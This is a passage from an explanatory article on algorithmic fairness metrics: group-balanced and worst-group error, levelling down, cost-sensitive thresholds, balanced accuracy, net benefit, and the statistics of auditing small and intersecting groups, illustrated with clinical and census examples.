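Martinez and colleagues also show that if the sets of predictors and losses are convex, every efficient predictor minimises some weighted sum of the group losses. Equal weights give the predictor with the lowest group-balanced loss. The minimax predictor minimises the worst-off group's loss, and its weights need not be equal because they depend on how hard each group is to predict.

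They compared the approaches on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using clinical notes to predict which patients would die. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, and the groups ranged in size from 0.4% to 57% of the data. The table gives their accuracies as error rates.

| Predictor | Overall error | Average of group errors | Worst-group error | Largest gap (points) |
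|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 38.1% | 81.0% | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 20.6% | 22.5% | 33.2% | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 23.8% | 21.7% | 27.4% | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then equalised | 27.6% | 27.7% | 28.0% | 11.4 |

The ordinary predictor was wrong about four in five members of its worst-served group. Equal sampling reduced that to one in three but nearly doubled the overall error. Minimax training lowered the worst-group error by another 6 points. The average group error differs by only 0.8 points between equal sampling and minimax training, which is less than the variation between runs. The groups are defined partly by outcome, so the experiment mixes balancing over demographic groups with balancing over outcomes. Martinez and colleagues report that ordinary training did poorly on patients who died, so much of the improvement probably comes from predicting death more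 often.

The smaller group can also have the lower error, as women do in the Adult census data. Balancing then gives extra weight to the group that needs it less. With a simple linear model, Martinez and colleagues measured errors of 7.7% for women and 19.5% for men under ordinary training, 7.7% and 19.7% under equal sampling, and 8.1% and 19.0% under minimax training. These changes are all about as large as the variation between runs, but they illustrate that minimizing the group-balanced error favors small groups, while minimizing the worst-group error favors whichever group has the highest error, regardless of its size.

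The worst-group error can also give minority mistakes an extreme weight relative to majority mistakes. Suppose a developer starting from Q could lower the minority's error from 12% to 11.8% by raising the majority's from 6% to 11.8%. This would avoid one minority mistake and add 551 majority mistakes. The worst-group error would improve, but the group-balanced error would worsen, because it rises whenever avoiding one minority mistake adds more than 19 majority mistakes.

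The worst-off group may also be one whose outcomes nobody can predict well. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares the worst-group criterion with minimax regret, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error attainable for that group. If the lowest attainable errors were 2% for the majority and 11% for the minority, Q's errors of 6% and 12% would exceed them by 4 points and 1 point. Under minimax regret, the priority would then be to reduce the majority's error, although it is half the minority's.

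### Equal persons or equal groups

The choice between these measures is partly moral. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) classify ways to rank pairs of group errors. They call a designer who minimises the overall error utilitarian, and one who minimises the worst-group error Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. They note that the utilitarian ranking gives the minority less weight as a group because it has fewer members. The group-balanced error belongs to a broader family in their classification, in which the designer may give each group any positive weight.

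The argument for the overall error is that it gives every person the same weight. A majority patient whose illness a predictor misses is as ill as a minority patient in the same position, and it is hard to justify to the first patient why their missed diagnosis should count one nineteenth as much. For this reason, *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) argues that the choice is between two kinds of fairness, rather than between fairness and accuracy, because a utilitarian design also reflects a view of what is fair. The paper also reports, from experiments that included a group-averaged loss, that an egalitarian approach can conflict sharply with Rawlsian aims.

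One case for weighting groups unequally starts from Lazar and Stone's argument, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), that designers of data, sensors and models have routinely treated advantaged people as the normal case, and that the resulting tools help to sustain everyone else's disadvantage. Under their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. If the minority in the example is disadvantaged, model P fails this test, because switching to Q would lower the minority's error by 28 points and raise the majority's by 2. It is less clear whether Q passes, because switching from Q to R would lower the minority's error by 12 points and raise the majority's by 10.5, and the principle doesn't define "disproportionate" numerically.

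This argument supports a relative weight above 1, but it doesn't support (1 − α)/α. Lazar and Stone base priority on social disadvantage, and a disadvantaged group can be large. They also treat underperformance as less unjust when it has an innocent statistical cause. The weights in the group-balanced error depend on neither disadvantage nor the cause of underperformance. The measure is easier to defend as a description of how well the predictor works for a typical group, when each group's performance is of separate interest. For choosing between predictors, a relative weight that the designer states and justifies seems better than one set by group sizes.

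Some philosophers doubt that group error rates are the right thing to measure. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply to Sune Holm, who had defended equal performance across groups by applying the principle that people with equal claims deserve equal chances. They object that the principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, which equal group rates do not equalise. With the hidden subgroup in model Q, for example, the minority's error rate is 12%, but if 450 members face a 4% chance of a mistake and the other 50 face an 84% chance, no member faces a 12% chance.

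Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give group measures a more modest role. They argue that most theories of justice describe how benefits should be distributed among individuals, and that no real system achieves the ideal distribution. Group measures test whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups. An evaluator needs to check both the overall distribution and the differences between groups, because a system can spread its failures evenly over groups and still fail far too many people. Hertweck et al. point out that Rawls is an exception, since he illustrates his principle with a representative member of the worst-off social class. His theory is therefore closer to the worst-group error than most later philosophy of justice.

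In *Affirmative Algorithms*, a paper on risk assessment before criminal trials, Zhang (2022) argues that equal accuracy is hard to measure and would not ensure equal justice even if a predictor achieved it.

### The levelling-down objection

Model T has no error gap, yet both groups would be better off with Q. This is a case of levelling down, which achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The levelling-down objection is a standard philosophical argument against egalitarianism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, and several writers after them have used it against fairness criteria for algorithms.

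If a change raises one group's error and lowers no other group's, the overall error and the group-balanced error both rise, and the worst-group error either rises or stays the same. The change can count as an improvement only when judged by the error gap or by a requirement of equal errors.

Martinez and colleagues show that a predictor with the same error in every group never gives any group a lower error than the minimax predictor does. This is because the minimax predictor has the lowest possible worst-group error, and the shared error cannot be lower than that. The last row of the intensive-care table gives a measured example. After minimax training, Martinez and colleagues applied a correction designed to equalise the groups' accuracies. The largest gap fell from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but the average of the group errors rose from 21.7% to 27.7%, and the worst-group error did not improve.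 They leave it to policymakers to decide whether to apply the correction.

Equalising error rates can also harm people in both groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening benefits anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%. If everyone above that threshold is screened, the false negative rate is 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients, because a larger share of White patients with diabetes had low estimated risks. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would equalise the rates at 0.7%. White patients with risks between 0.9% and 1.5% would then undergo screening that burdens them more than it helps, and Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss screening that would help them. The conclusion depends on 1.5% being the right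 threshold for both groups, but any other common threshold would lead to the same kind of problem.

Whether a developer faces this choice depends on the predictor's inputs. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a high-or-low score predicts a yes-or-no outcome. A rule that follows the score is wrong about 25% of one group and 33.3% of the other. Let k be the rule's chance of answering yes to a high score minus its chance of answering yes to a low one. The group errors are then

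½ − k/4 and ½ − k/6,

so the gap is k/12 when k is positive. Following the score means k = 1, which gives both groups their lowest possible error. Any smaller positive k narrows the gap and raises both errors. The gap disappears only at k = 0, when the rule ignores the score and is wrong about half of each group.

Liang and colleagues call inputs "group-skewed" if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. They call inputs "group-balanced", a label unrelated to the group-balanced error, if each group has the lower error under its own best rule. They prove that with group-balanced inputs, raising both errors to narrow the gap is never optimal for anyone who values both low errors and a small gap. With group-skewed inputs, it is optimal for some people who value both. If the predictor takes group membership as an input, a developer can minimise each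 group's error separately, and narrowing the gap further only makes the better-served group worse off.

Some people do make that choice. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and colleagues in which 31% of subjects chose payments that were more equal but lower for everyone, though such preferences were rarer in other studies. Hertweck and colleagues note that the philosophers Cohen and Temkin accept levelling down as part of what justice means, before weighing justice against other values. On that view, T is better than Q in one respect, but anyone who also cares about accuracy can still choose Q.

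The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints, which helps to clarify the disagreement. A member of the minority under model P can make the non-comparative complaint that a 40% error rate is too high for anyone, or the comparative complaint that it is ten times the majority's. Raising the majority's error rate to 40% resolves the comparative complaint but not the non-comparative one. Lazar and Stone's principle avoids this problem because it requires better performance for disadvantaged groups, which can't be achieved by making performance worse for others.

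*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* keeps equality as the aim but adds a minimum level of benefit for each group. A high enough minimum for the better-off group prevents levelling down. If the maximum allowed errors in the running example were Q's 6% and 12%, T would exceed the limit for both groups, and a developer could narrow the gap only by reducing the minority's error. In Liang and colleagues' example, the same kind of limit would leave the whole 8.3-point gap in place, because no rule based on that score can lower either group's error. Narrowing it would require new information that predicts outcomes better for the worse-served group.

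## Balancing over outcomes and setting costs for errors

The group-balanced error weights a mistake by the size of the person's group and ignores what kind of mistake it is. But a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy do different harm, whoever the patient is. A cost-sensitive loss can reflect that difference. If a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, the average loss per person is

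loss = C_FP × (share of people with false positives) + C_FN × (share of people with false negatives).

When both costs are 1, this is the overall error. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples of costs that are not in money.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a risk r of a positive outcome. A yes is wrong with probability 1 − r, so its expected cost is (1 − r)C_FP. A no is wrong with probability r, so its expected cost is rC_FN. Yes is at least as good as no when

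(1 − r)C_FP ≤ rC_FN, which means r ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the best threshold, t. If the costs are equal, t = 0.5. If a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, t = 1/5 = 0.2. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, C_FN/C_FP = (1 − t)/t, so anyone who picks a threshold for calibrated risks also picks a cost ratio. The best prediction can be the less likely one, as in Elkan's example, where a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

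Correct answers can have costs or benefits too. In Elkan's general formula, C_FP becomes how much more a yes costs than a no for someone with a negative outcome, and C_FN becomes how much more a no costs than a yes for someone with a positive one. All the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way, so both refusals must cost the same. With refusal as the baseline, a refusal would cost 0, a default 5 and a repaid loan −1.

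Under both versions, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 1/6. Both also rank lending rules identically on the same applicants, but their comparisons differ when the mix of applicants changes. Elkan compares a bank that approves one applicant who would repay and one who would default, and refuses one of each, with a bank that lends to four people who all repay. The first loses 4 and the second gains 4, a difference of 8, but the published costs are 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The same discrepancy would distort a comparison of average costs between two demographic groups with different default rates.

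### The costs that outcome balancing implies

Menon and Williamson write the cost-sensitive loss with one parameter, c. A false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, so the best threshold is c itself. If b is the population's base rate, then

loss = b(1 − c) × false negative rate + (1 − b)c × false positive rate.

When c = b, both rates are multiplied by b(1 − b), so the loss is 2b(1 − b) times the outcome-balanced error. Because that factor is fixed for a given population, minimising the outcome-balanced error is the same as minimising a cost-sensitive loss in which a false negative costs (1 − b)/b times as much as a false positive.

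This ratio has the same form as (1 − α)/α, the relative weight in the group-balanced error, but it uses the share of positive outcomes instead of the minority's share, α.

| Base rate | Best threshold | False alarms that count as much as one missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 99 |

When a disease has a base rate of 10%, the balanced error rate gives a missed case nine times the weight of a false alarm, whether or not anyone judged it to be nine times as bad. If the disease becomes half as common, the ratio rises to 19, even though the illness and its treatment haven't changed.

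The ratio explains why the hospital's two analysts disagreed about lowering the threshold. At the hospital's base rate of 20%, the outcome-balanced error falls if a change adds fewer than four false alarms for each miss avoided. The lower threshold avoided 20 misses and added 40 false alarms, or two for each miss avoided, so the outcome-balanced error fell. The overall error gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so it rose from 9% to 11%.

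Doctors who think about the decision itself can arrive at a very different ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. In the 894 women in the validation study, 49% of the tumours were malignant. Outcome balancing would therefore set the threshold at about 49%, above the clinicians' range, and treat a missed cancer as about as bad as an unnecessary operation.

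### Balancing outcomes within each group

Suppose 5% of the majority and 20% of the minority have some condition, and a hospital minimises the outcome-balanced error separately in each group. It then flags majority patients whose risk is above 5% and minority patients whose risk is above 20%. Among 100 majority patients who each have a 10% risk, the hospital flags everyone, finding about 10 cases and raising about 90 false alarms. Among 100 minority patients with the same risk, it flags nobody and misses about 10 cases.

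The implied cost of a missed case equals that of 19 false alarms in the majority and 4 in the minority. Minority patients therefore need a higher risk to be flagged, even though the disease is four times as common in their group, and this threshold rises if the disease spreads. If the minority's base rate went from 20% to 30%, a minority patient with a 25% risk would no longer be flagged.

Balancing outcomes over the whole population avoids this, because it produces one threshold. If the minority is 20% of the population and the base rates are 5% in the majority and 20% in the minority, the overall base rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. A hospital can also state its error costs directly, with the same cost ratio for everyone or a different one for each group.

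| Rule | Majority threshold | Minority threshold | Majority patient at 10% risk | Minority patient at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance outcomes within each group | 0.05 | 0.20 | Flag | No flag |
| Balance outcomes over everyone | 0.08 | 0.08 | Flag | Flag |
| One miss = 9 false alarms for everyone | 0.10 | 0.10 | Flag | Flag |
| One miss = 9 false alarms for the majority, 19 for the minority | 0.10 | 0.05 | Flag | Flag |

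The last rule also treats patients with equal risk differently, since it flags a minority patient with a 7% risk but not a majority patient with the same risk. A hospital might defend this by arguing that minority patients are less likely to get a second diagnosis elsewhere. That reason could be wrong, but others can examine it. Balancing within groups creates a similar difference in treatment without any reason, and in this example the difference is in the opposite direction.

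Parity conditions also imply group-specific costs. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* that, under a limit on disparity, the predictor with the lowest cost-sensitive loss still compares each person's risk with a threshold, but the threshold depends on the person's probable group and outcome. Their result covers accuracy parity, which earlier results of this kind left out.

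For demographic parity, the shift depends on group size. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds for a group-aware predictor when both kinds of mistake cost the same. If parity requires more positive predictions for the minority, the thresholds are

0.5 − k/α for the minority and 0.5 + k/(1 − α) for the majority,

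where k grows as the permitted gap shrinks. With α = 20% and k = 0.04, they are 0.30 and 0.55. A miss then counts as about 2.3 false alarms in the minority and 0.8 in the majority. The minority's threshold moves (1 − α)/α times as far as the majority's, so the smaller the group, the more its implied costs depart from equality.

### The lowest cost that any predictor could reach

A group's loss may be high because the predictor is poor or because nobody could predict the outcome well. Sharma and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart when costs differ by group. Let a group's threshold be t, with a false positive costing t and a false negative 1 − t. For a person whose true risk is r, a no has an expected cost of (1 − t)r and a yes has an expected cost of t(1 − r). The best possible predictor gives the cheaper answer, so the lowest achievable loss is the population average of

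min((1 − t)r, t(1 − r)).

For a patient at 10% risk in the group with threshold 0.05, the expected cost is 0.095 for answering no and 0.045 for answering yes, so yes is the better answer. With a threshold of 0.20, the costs are 0.08 for no and 0.18 for yes, so no is better. The estimator averages the smaller cost over a sample and needs only each person's risk and group.

With 10,000 people, Sharma and colleagues' guarantee puts the estimate within about 0.005 of the true value with 95% probability. Losses on this scale are small, so this margin is relatively large. For example, predicting "no" for everyone in a group with a base rate of 5% and a threshold of 0.05 gives an average loss of only 0.0475 per person.

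The guarantee also assumes that the true risks are known, which they seldom are. Sharma and colleagues knew them for a synthetic dataset. For a set of images, they used the share of human labellers who chose each label, and for the Adult census data they used the predictions of a logistic regression. The Adult estimate is therefore the lowest achievable loss only if the regression's predicted risks are right. When they used the same approach to estimate the best possible trade-off between error and parity, their curve lay below those of all the competing methods except one, which computes a different lower bound for demographic parity.

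Small groups make the parity version harder to estimate because its thresholds depend on group shares, which must also be estimated from the sample. For a fixed strength of the parity penalty, the sample size that guarantees an accurate threshold can grow with the fourth power of 1/α, where α is the group's share, so halving that share could multiply the sample size by 16.

### Outcome balancing, equalized odds and group errors

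Outcome balancing ignores group membership, but it can still limit group errors when a predictor satisfies equalized odds. Both groups then share one false positive rate and one false negative rate, and a group with base rate b has the error

e = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × false negative rate.

This is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed the larger one. If both rates are low, both groups have low errors. Zhao and colleagues turn this observation into bounds. Writing S for the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, which is twice the outcome-balanced error, they prove that equalized odds implies

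e0 + e1 ≤ 2S.

They also bound the error gap when equalized odds holds only approximately:

error gap ≤ difference in base rates × S + 2 × equalized-odds gap.

The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in false positive rate and in false negative rate. If a predictor has the population's false positive and false negative rates in both groups, its error gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between those two rates, which is at most the first term. Replacing the population's rates with each group's own rates changes each group's error by at most the equalized-odds gap, so the error gap changes by at most twice that amount, which is the last term.

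The hospital's predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly, with rates of 5% and 25%, so it shows how loose the bounds are.

| | Actual value | Zhao and colleagues' bound | From the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of group errors | 21% | 60% | at most 50% |
| Larger group error | 13% | 33.75% | at most 25% |
| Error gap | 5 points | 7.5 points | exactly 5 points |

The simple weighted-average argument always does at least as well. Under equalized odds, the bound on the error gap is exact only if one of the two error rates is zero or the base rates are equal.

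Because the bound is loose, lowering the outcome-balanced error lowers the bound on the error gap but does not necessarily lower the gap itself. For example, a predictor with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups has an outcome-balanced error of 20%, which is worse than the hospital's 15%, but its error gap is zero because the two rates are equal.

Zhao and colleagues also show that equalized odds never widens the gap in positive predictions beyond the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect predictor would have. The two are related by

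gap in positive predictions = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

and the last factor is at most 1 in size. For the hospital, this gives 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.05) = 17.5 points, the difference between the 33% and 15.5% of patients who receive a yes.

### Training with balanced outcomes on Adult and COMPAS

Zhao and colleagues built a training method on these results.

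1. An encoder network turns each person's record into an internal representation.
2. A predictor network uses the representation to predict the outcome. Each person's loss has a weight inversely proportional to the frequency of their outcome, so the total approximates the outcome-balanced error. The loss is a smooth one because minimising a count of mistakes directly is computationally intractable.
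3. Two adversary networks try to guess each person's group from the representation. One sees only people with negative outcomes and the other only people with positive outcomes.
4. The encoder learns to help the predictor and hinder the adversaries, and a penalty sets how much the adversaries matter.

If neither adversary can do better than guessing, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of representations in both groups. Any predictor that uses only the representation then satisfies equalized odds. The method needs group membership during training but not afterwards.

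The comparison included an ordinary network, two earlier methods for reducing disparities, and a variant of the new method that kept both adversaries but dropped the outcome weights from the predictor's loss. This variant separates the effect of outcome balancing from that of the adversaries.

On the Adult census data, with sex as the group, every method except the full one left an error gap of about 12 percentage points. The full method brought it close to zero at the strongest penalty. The variant had a small equalized-odds gap but still had the large error gap, so the adversaries alone were not enough. The base rates differ by 19.7 points, so by the exact relation, a 12-point error gap under equalized odds requires the miss rate to exceed the false alarm rate by about 61 points. Only 24.6% of people had the higher income, and ordinary training tends to miss many cases of a rare outcome.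 Outcome balancing counts a miss about three times as heavily as a false alarm here, which brings the two rates closer together.

But the sum of group errors rose markedly. If it was no lower than the 27.5% of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network on the same data, then equal errors mean at least 13.75% for each sex, compared with 8.0% for women under that network. At least half of the 11.5-point gap would then have closed through worse predictions for women, which is the concern behind the levelling-down objection. However, the sum of group errors counts misses and false alarms equally, while the method was trained on a ratio of three to one, so this measure was bound to be unfavourable to it.

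COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Zhao and colleagues compared white and Black defendants, whose base rates were 40.0% and 52.9%. All the methods for reducing disparities lost accuracy as the penalty grew, but the full method lost the least. It also did slightly better than the variant on both parity and error. The overall base rate was 46.7%, so outcome balancing weighted a miss only 1.14 times as heavily as a false alarm and hardly changed the training goal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method suits datasets with balanced outcomes, which are also the datasets where outcome weights change the training goal least.

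### Net benefit and proper scoring rules

Ordinary accuracy, like outcome balancing, has an implicit cost ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of mistake cost the same. In sentencing, using accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally costly. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it.

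Net benefit makes the ratio explicit. The evaluator chooses a threshold t on clinical or other practical grounds and computes

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is calculated by subtracting one ninth of a true positive for each false positive. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, so its net benefit was 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43. It would have caught the other 20 cancers but led to 296 more unnecessary operations, or about 15 for each extra cancer caught, compared with the nine that are acceptable at this threshold.

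Balanced accuracy, which is one minus the outcome-balanced error, ranks predictors exactly as net benefit does when t equals the base rate b, because net benefit is then b × (true positive rate − false positive rate). For the hospital, with t = b = 20%, net benefit is 0.14 for the original predictor and 0.15 for the version with the lower threshold. If the hospital instead judged a miss to be only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, t would be 40% and the original would have the higher net benefit, at 0.123 compared with 0.117.

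Van Calster and colleagues also criticize balanced accuracy because it can give incorrect predicted risks a better score than correct ones. They call a measure proper if no incorrect set of predicted risks can score better on average than the correct set. Balanced accuracy is proper only when the decision threshold equals the base rate, and ordinary accuracy only when the threshold is 0.5.

Van Calster and colleagues show the consequence with ADNEX, which underestimated risk in the validation data, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. They corrected the risks without changing the order in which the model ranked patients. Sensitivity improved and specificity fell, a worthwhile trade-off if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. But accuracy and balanced accuracy at the 10% threshold both got worse, so an analyst who relied on either would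 have kept the uncorrected model. The later journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting net benefit along with a calibration plot, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, and a plot of predicted risks for each outcome.

Net benefit requires a threshold, which people may disagree about, whereas a proper scoring rule evaluates the predicted risks themselves. One such rule, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If someone with a positive outcome has a predicted risk s, the predictor wrongly classifies them as negative at every threshold c above s, at a cost of 1 − c each time. Adding up these costs from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss over all values of c between 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues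 state this result without the factor of two, an omission that does not affect any ranking. Log loss, the usual loss for training neural networks, is a similar average that gives much more weight to extreme cost ratios.

An average over every possible ratio includes many that no clinician would accept. Others had raised this objection to the Brier score, and Flores and colleagues answer it with versions that average only over a chosen range. For ADNEX, the range could be the clinicians' 5% to 40%. Risks of 60% and 90% would then count the same, because both lead to surgery at every threshold in the range. None of this applies directly when the number of places is fixed. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds, that number determines how many patients it admits, and the ranking of patients matters more than the error costs.

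Scores based on costs can also show why a model serves one group worse. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of death in intensive care. The model was better at ranking African American patients by risk than white patients. But when both groups were evaluated at the same death rate, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients, because the model's calibration was poor for them and almost perfect for white patients. African Americans were only about 10% of the dataset, and about 10% of patients died, so the numbers are too small for firm conclusions about the model.

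### Where balanced accuracy is useful

Balanced accuracy shows when a predictor fails to detect a rare outcome. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* gives the standard example: if 5% of people are positive, a predictor that always predicts a negative has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy also stays the same when only the base rate changes, which makes it easier to compare results from different populations.

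The second property is a weakness when the absolute number of false alarms matters. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) raises this concern about software that looks for early cancer of the oesophagus. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have cancer and the software's false positive and false negative rates are both 5%. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, but it gives 495 false alarms and only 95 correct ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a false alarm.

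Some uses involve no decision about individuals at all. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider developers who want to know which of two language models breaks a safety rule more often. A "judge", which is usually another language model, labels each response. If the true violation rates differ by some amount, the measured rates differ by that amount times

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

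J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of the true difference. In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and gave 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and gave 69. B was more accurate (90% against 85%), but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the models, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's two rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The gap between the two measures may not be the same for judges that developers would seriously consider.

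Their formula links base rates to positive predictions under equalized odds, with language models in place of demographic groups. It therefore works only if the judge or predictor has the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups. Suppose 20% of each group has a condition and a predictor misses 25% of cases in both, but its false positive rate is 5% in one group and 10% in the other. It then gives positive predictions to 19% of the first group and 23% of the second, a 4-point difference even though the condition is equally common in both. A single balanced accuracy for the whole population would not reveal that the false positive rates differ.

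## Measuring and interpreting a small group's error

Calculating the false positive rate separately for each group would reveal any difference between them. But a small group's error rates are imprecise because they come from few people. Even a precisely measured difference doesn't show that the predictor is at fault, since the outcome may be harder to predict in one group.

### Standard errors

Suppose a test includes m members of a group, and the predictor has the same independent chance e of being wrong about each of them. The number of mistakes has variance me(1 − e). Dividing by m gives the measured error rate, whose standard error is

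√(e(1 − e)/m).

In a reasonably large group, the measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. The group-balanced error is half the sum of two independent rates, so its standard error is

½√(SE0² + SE1²),

where SE0 and SE1 are the standard errors of the two group errors. The table applies these formulas to model Q, with 9,500 majority and 500 minority members in the test.

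| Measure | Value | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority error | 6% | 0.24 | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| Minority error | 12% | 1.45 | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| Overall error | 6.3% | 0.24 | 5.8% to 6.8% |
| Group-balanced error | 9% | 0.74 | 7.6% to 10.4% |

The group-balanced error is about three times less precise than the overall error, although both come from the same 10,000 people. The minority contributes 97% of the balanced error's variance, so testing more majority members would hardly help. Testing 5,000 people from each group instead would cut the balanced error's standard error to 0.28 points, if each sample is representative of its group.

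Model R's group-balanced error was 0.7 points lower than model Q's, but that is only about one standard error of the difference. A test of this size is too imprecise to show which model is better on that measure.

The formula also fails when mistakes are very rare. Model R made no mistakes about the 500 minority members, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a predictor with a true error of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 500 predictions.

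### Effective sample size

Weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If every person's error has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². An unweighted average over k people has variance σ²/k. The two are equally precise when

k = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights),

and this k is the effective sample size. Inverse-frequency weights are 1/(1 − α) for the majority and 1/α for the minority. Over n people they add up to 2n, and their squares add up to n/(1 − α) + n/α = n/(α(1 − α)). The effective sample size is therefore

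4α(1 − α)n.

If the minority makes up a fraction α of the n people in a test set, the balanced error is about as precise as an ordinary error rate measured on 4α(1 − α)n people. With α = 5% and n = 10,000, that is 1,900 people. This number can never exceed four times the number of minority members, αn, however many majority members the test includes. For model Q, the balanced error is slightly less precise than 1,900 people would imply, because the minority has the higher error rate and estimates of error rates nearer 50% vary more.

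### Rates among positive cases

False negative rates are less precise still, because only people with a positive outcome count towards them. If 10% of the 500 minority members have a positive outcome, there are 50 such cases. With a false negative rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 43%. A difference from the majority's rate must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

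Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, made the same point about sample size and tested its consequences on synthetic patients. They compared 15 ways of dividing the patients into groups, such as by insurance or income, across 16 diseases. The size of a disparity only moderately predicted how often it reached statistical significance (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each disparity by the smallest one the test could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. They warn that an audit can find no disparity either because none exists or because the group was too small for the test to detect one, and the printed result looks the same in both cases.

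### Tests for small and intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than ten patients.

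Many audits compare each group's disparity with a fixed tolerance, such as 10 percentage points, whatever the group's size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tolerance with a statistical test. The main version of the test compares a group's rate of positive predictions with everyone else's.

1. Count the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group.
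2. If all four counts are at least 30, divide the difference in rates by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This is a Wald test.
3. If any count is below 30, start from the assumption that all combinations of the underlying probabilities are equally plausible, update it with the counts, and draw many possible values of the difference from the result.
4. Report a disparity if the 95% interval excludes zero.

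The method also shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 30% of the whole population receives a negative prediction, a group of ten needs at least six negative predictions to show a disadvantage. If 90% of the population does, a group needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if all of them receive negative predictions. If 35 people were treated like everyone else, the probability that all of them would receive negative predictions is 0.9^35, or 2.5%.

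Ferrara and colleagues trained predictors on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed 10-point tolerance indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while the significance test found no significant disparity in any of them. For one large Adult group, the disparity was within the tolerance but statistically significant. The test's results are more stable, but for the small group they show only that the data cannot distinguish a disparity from chance.

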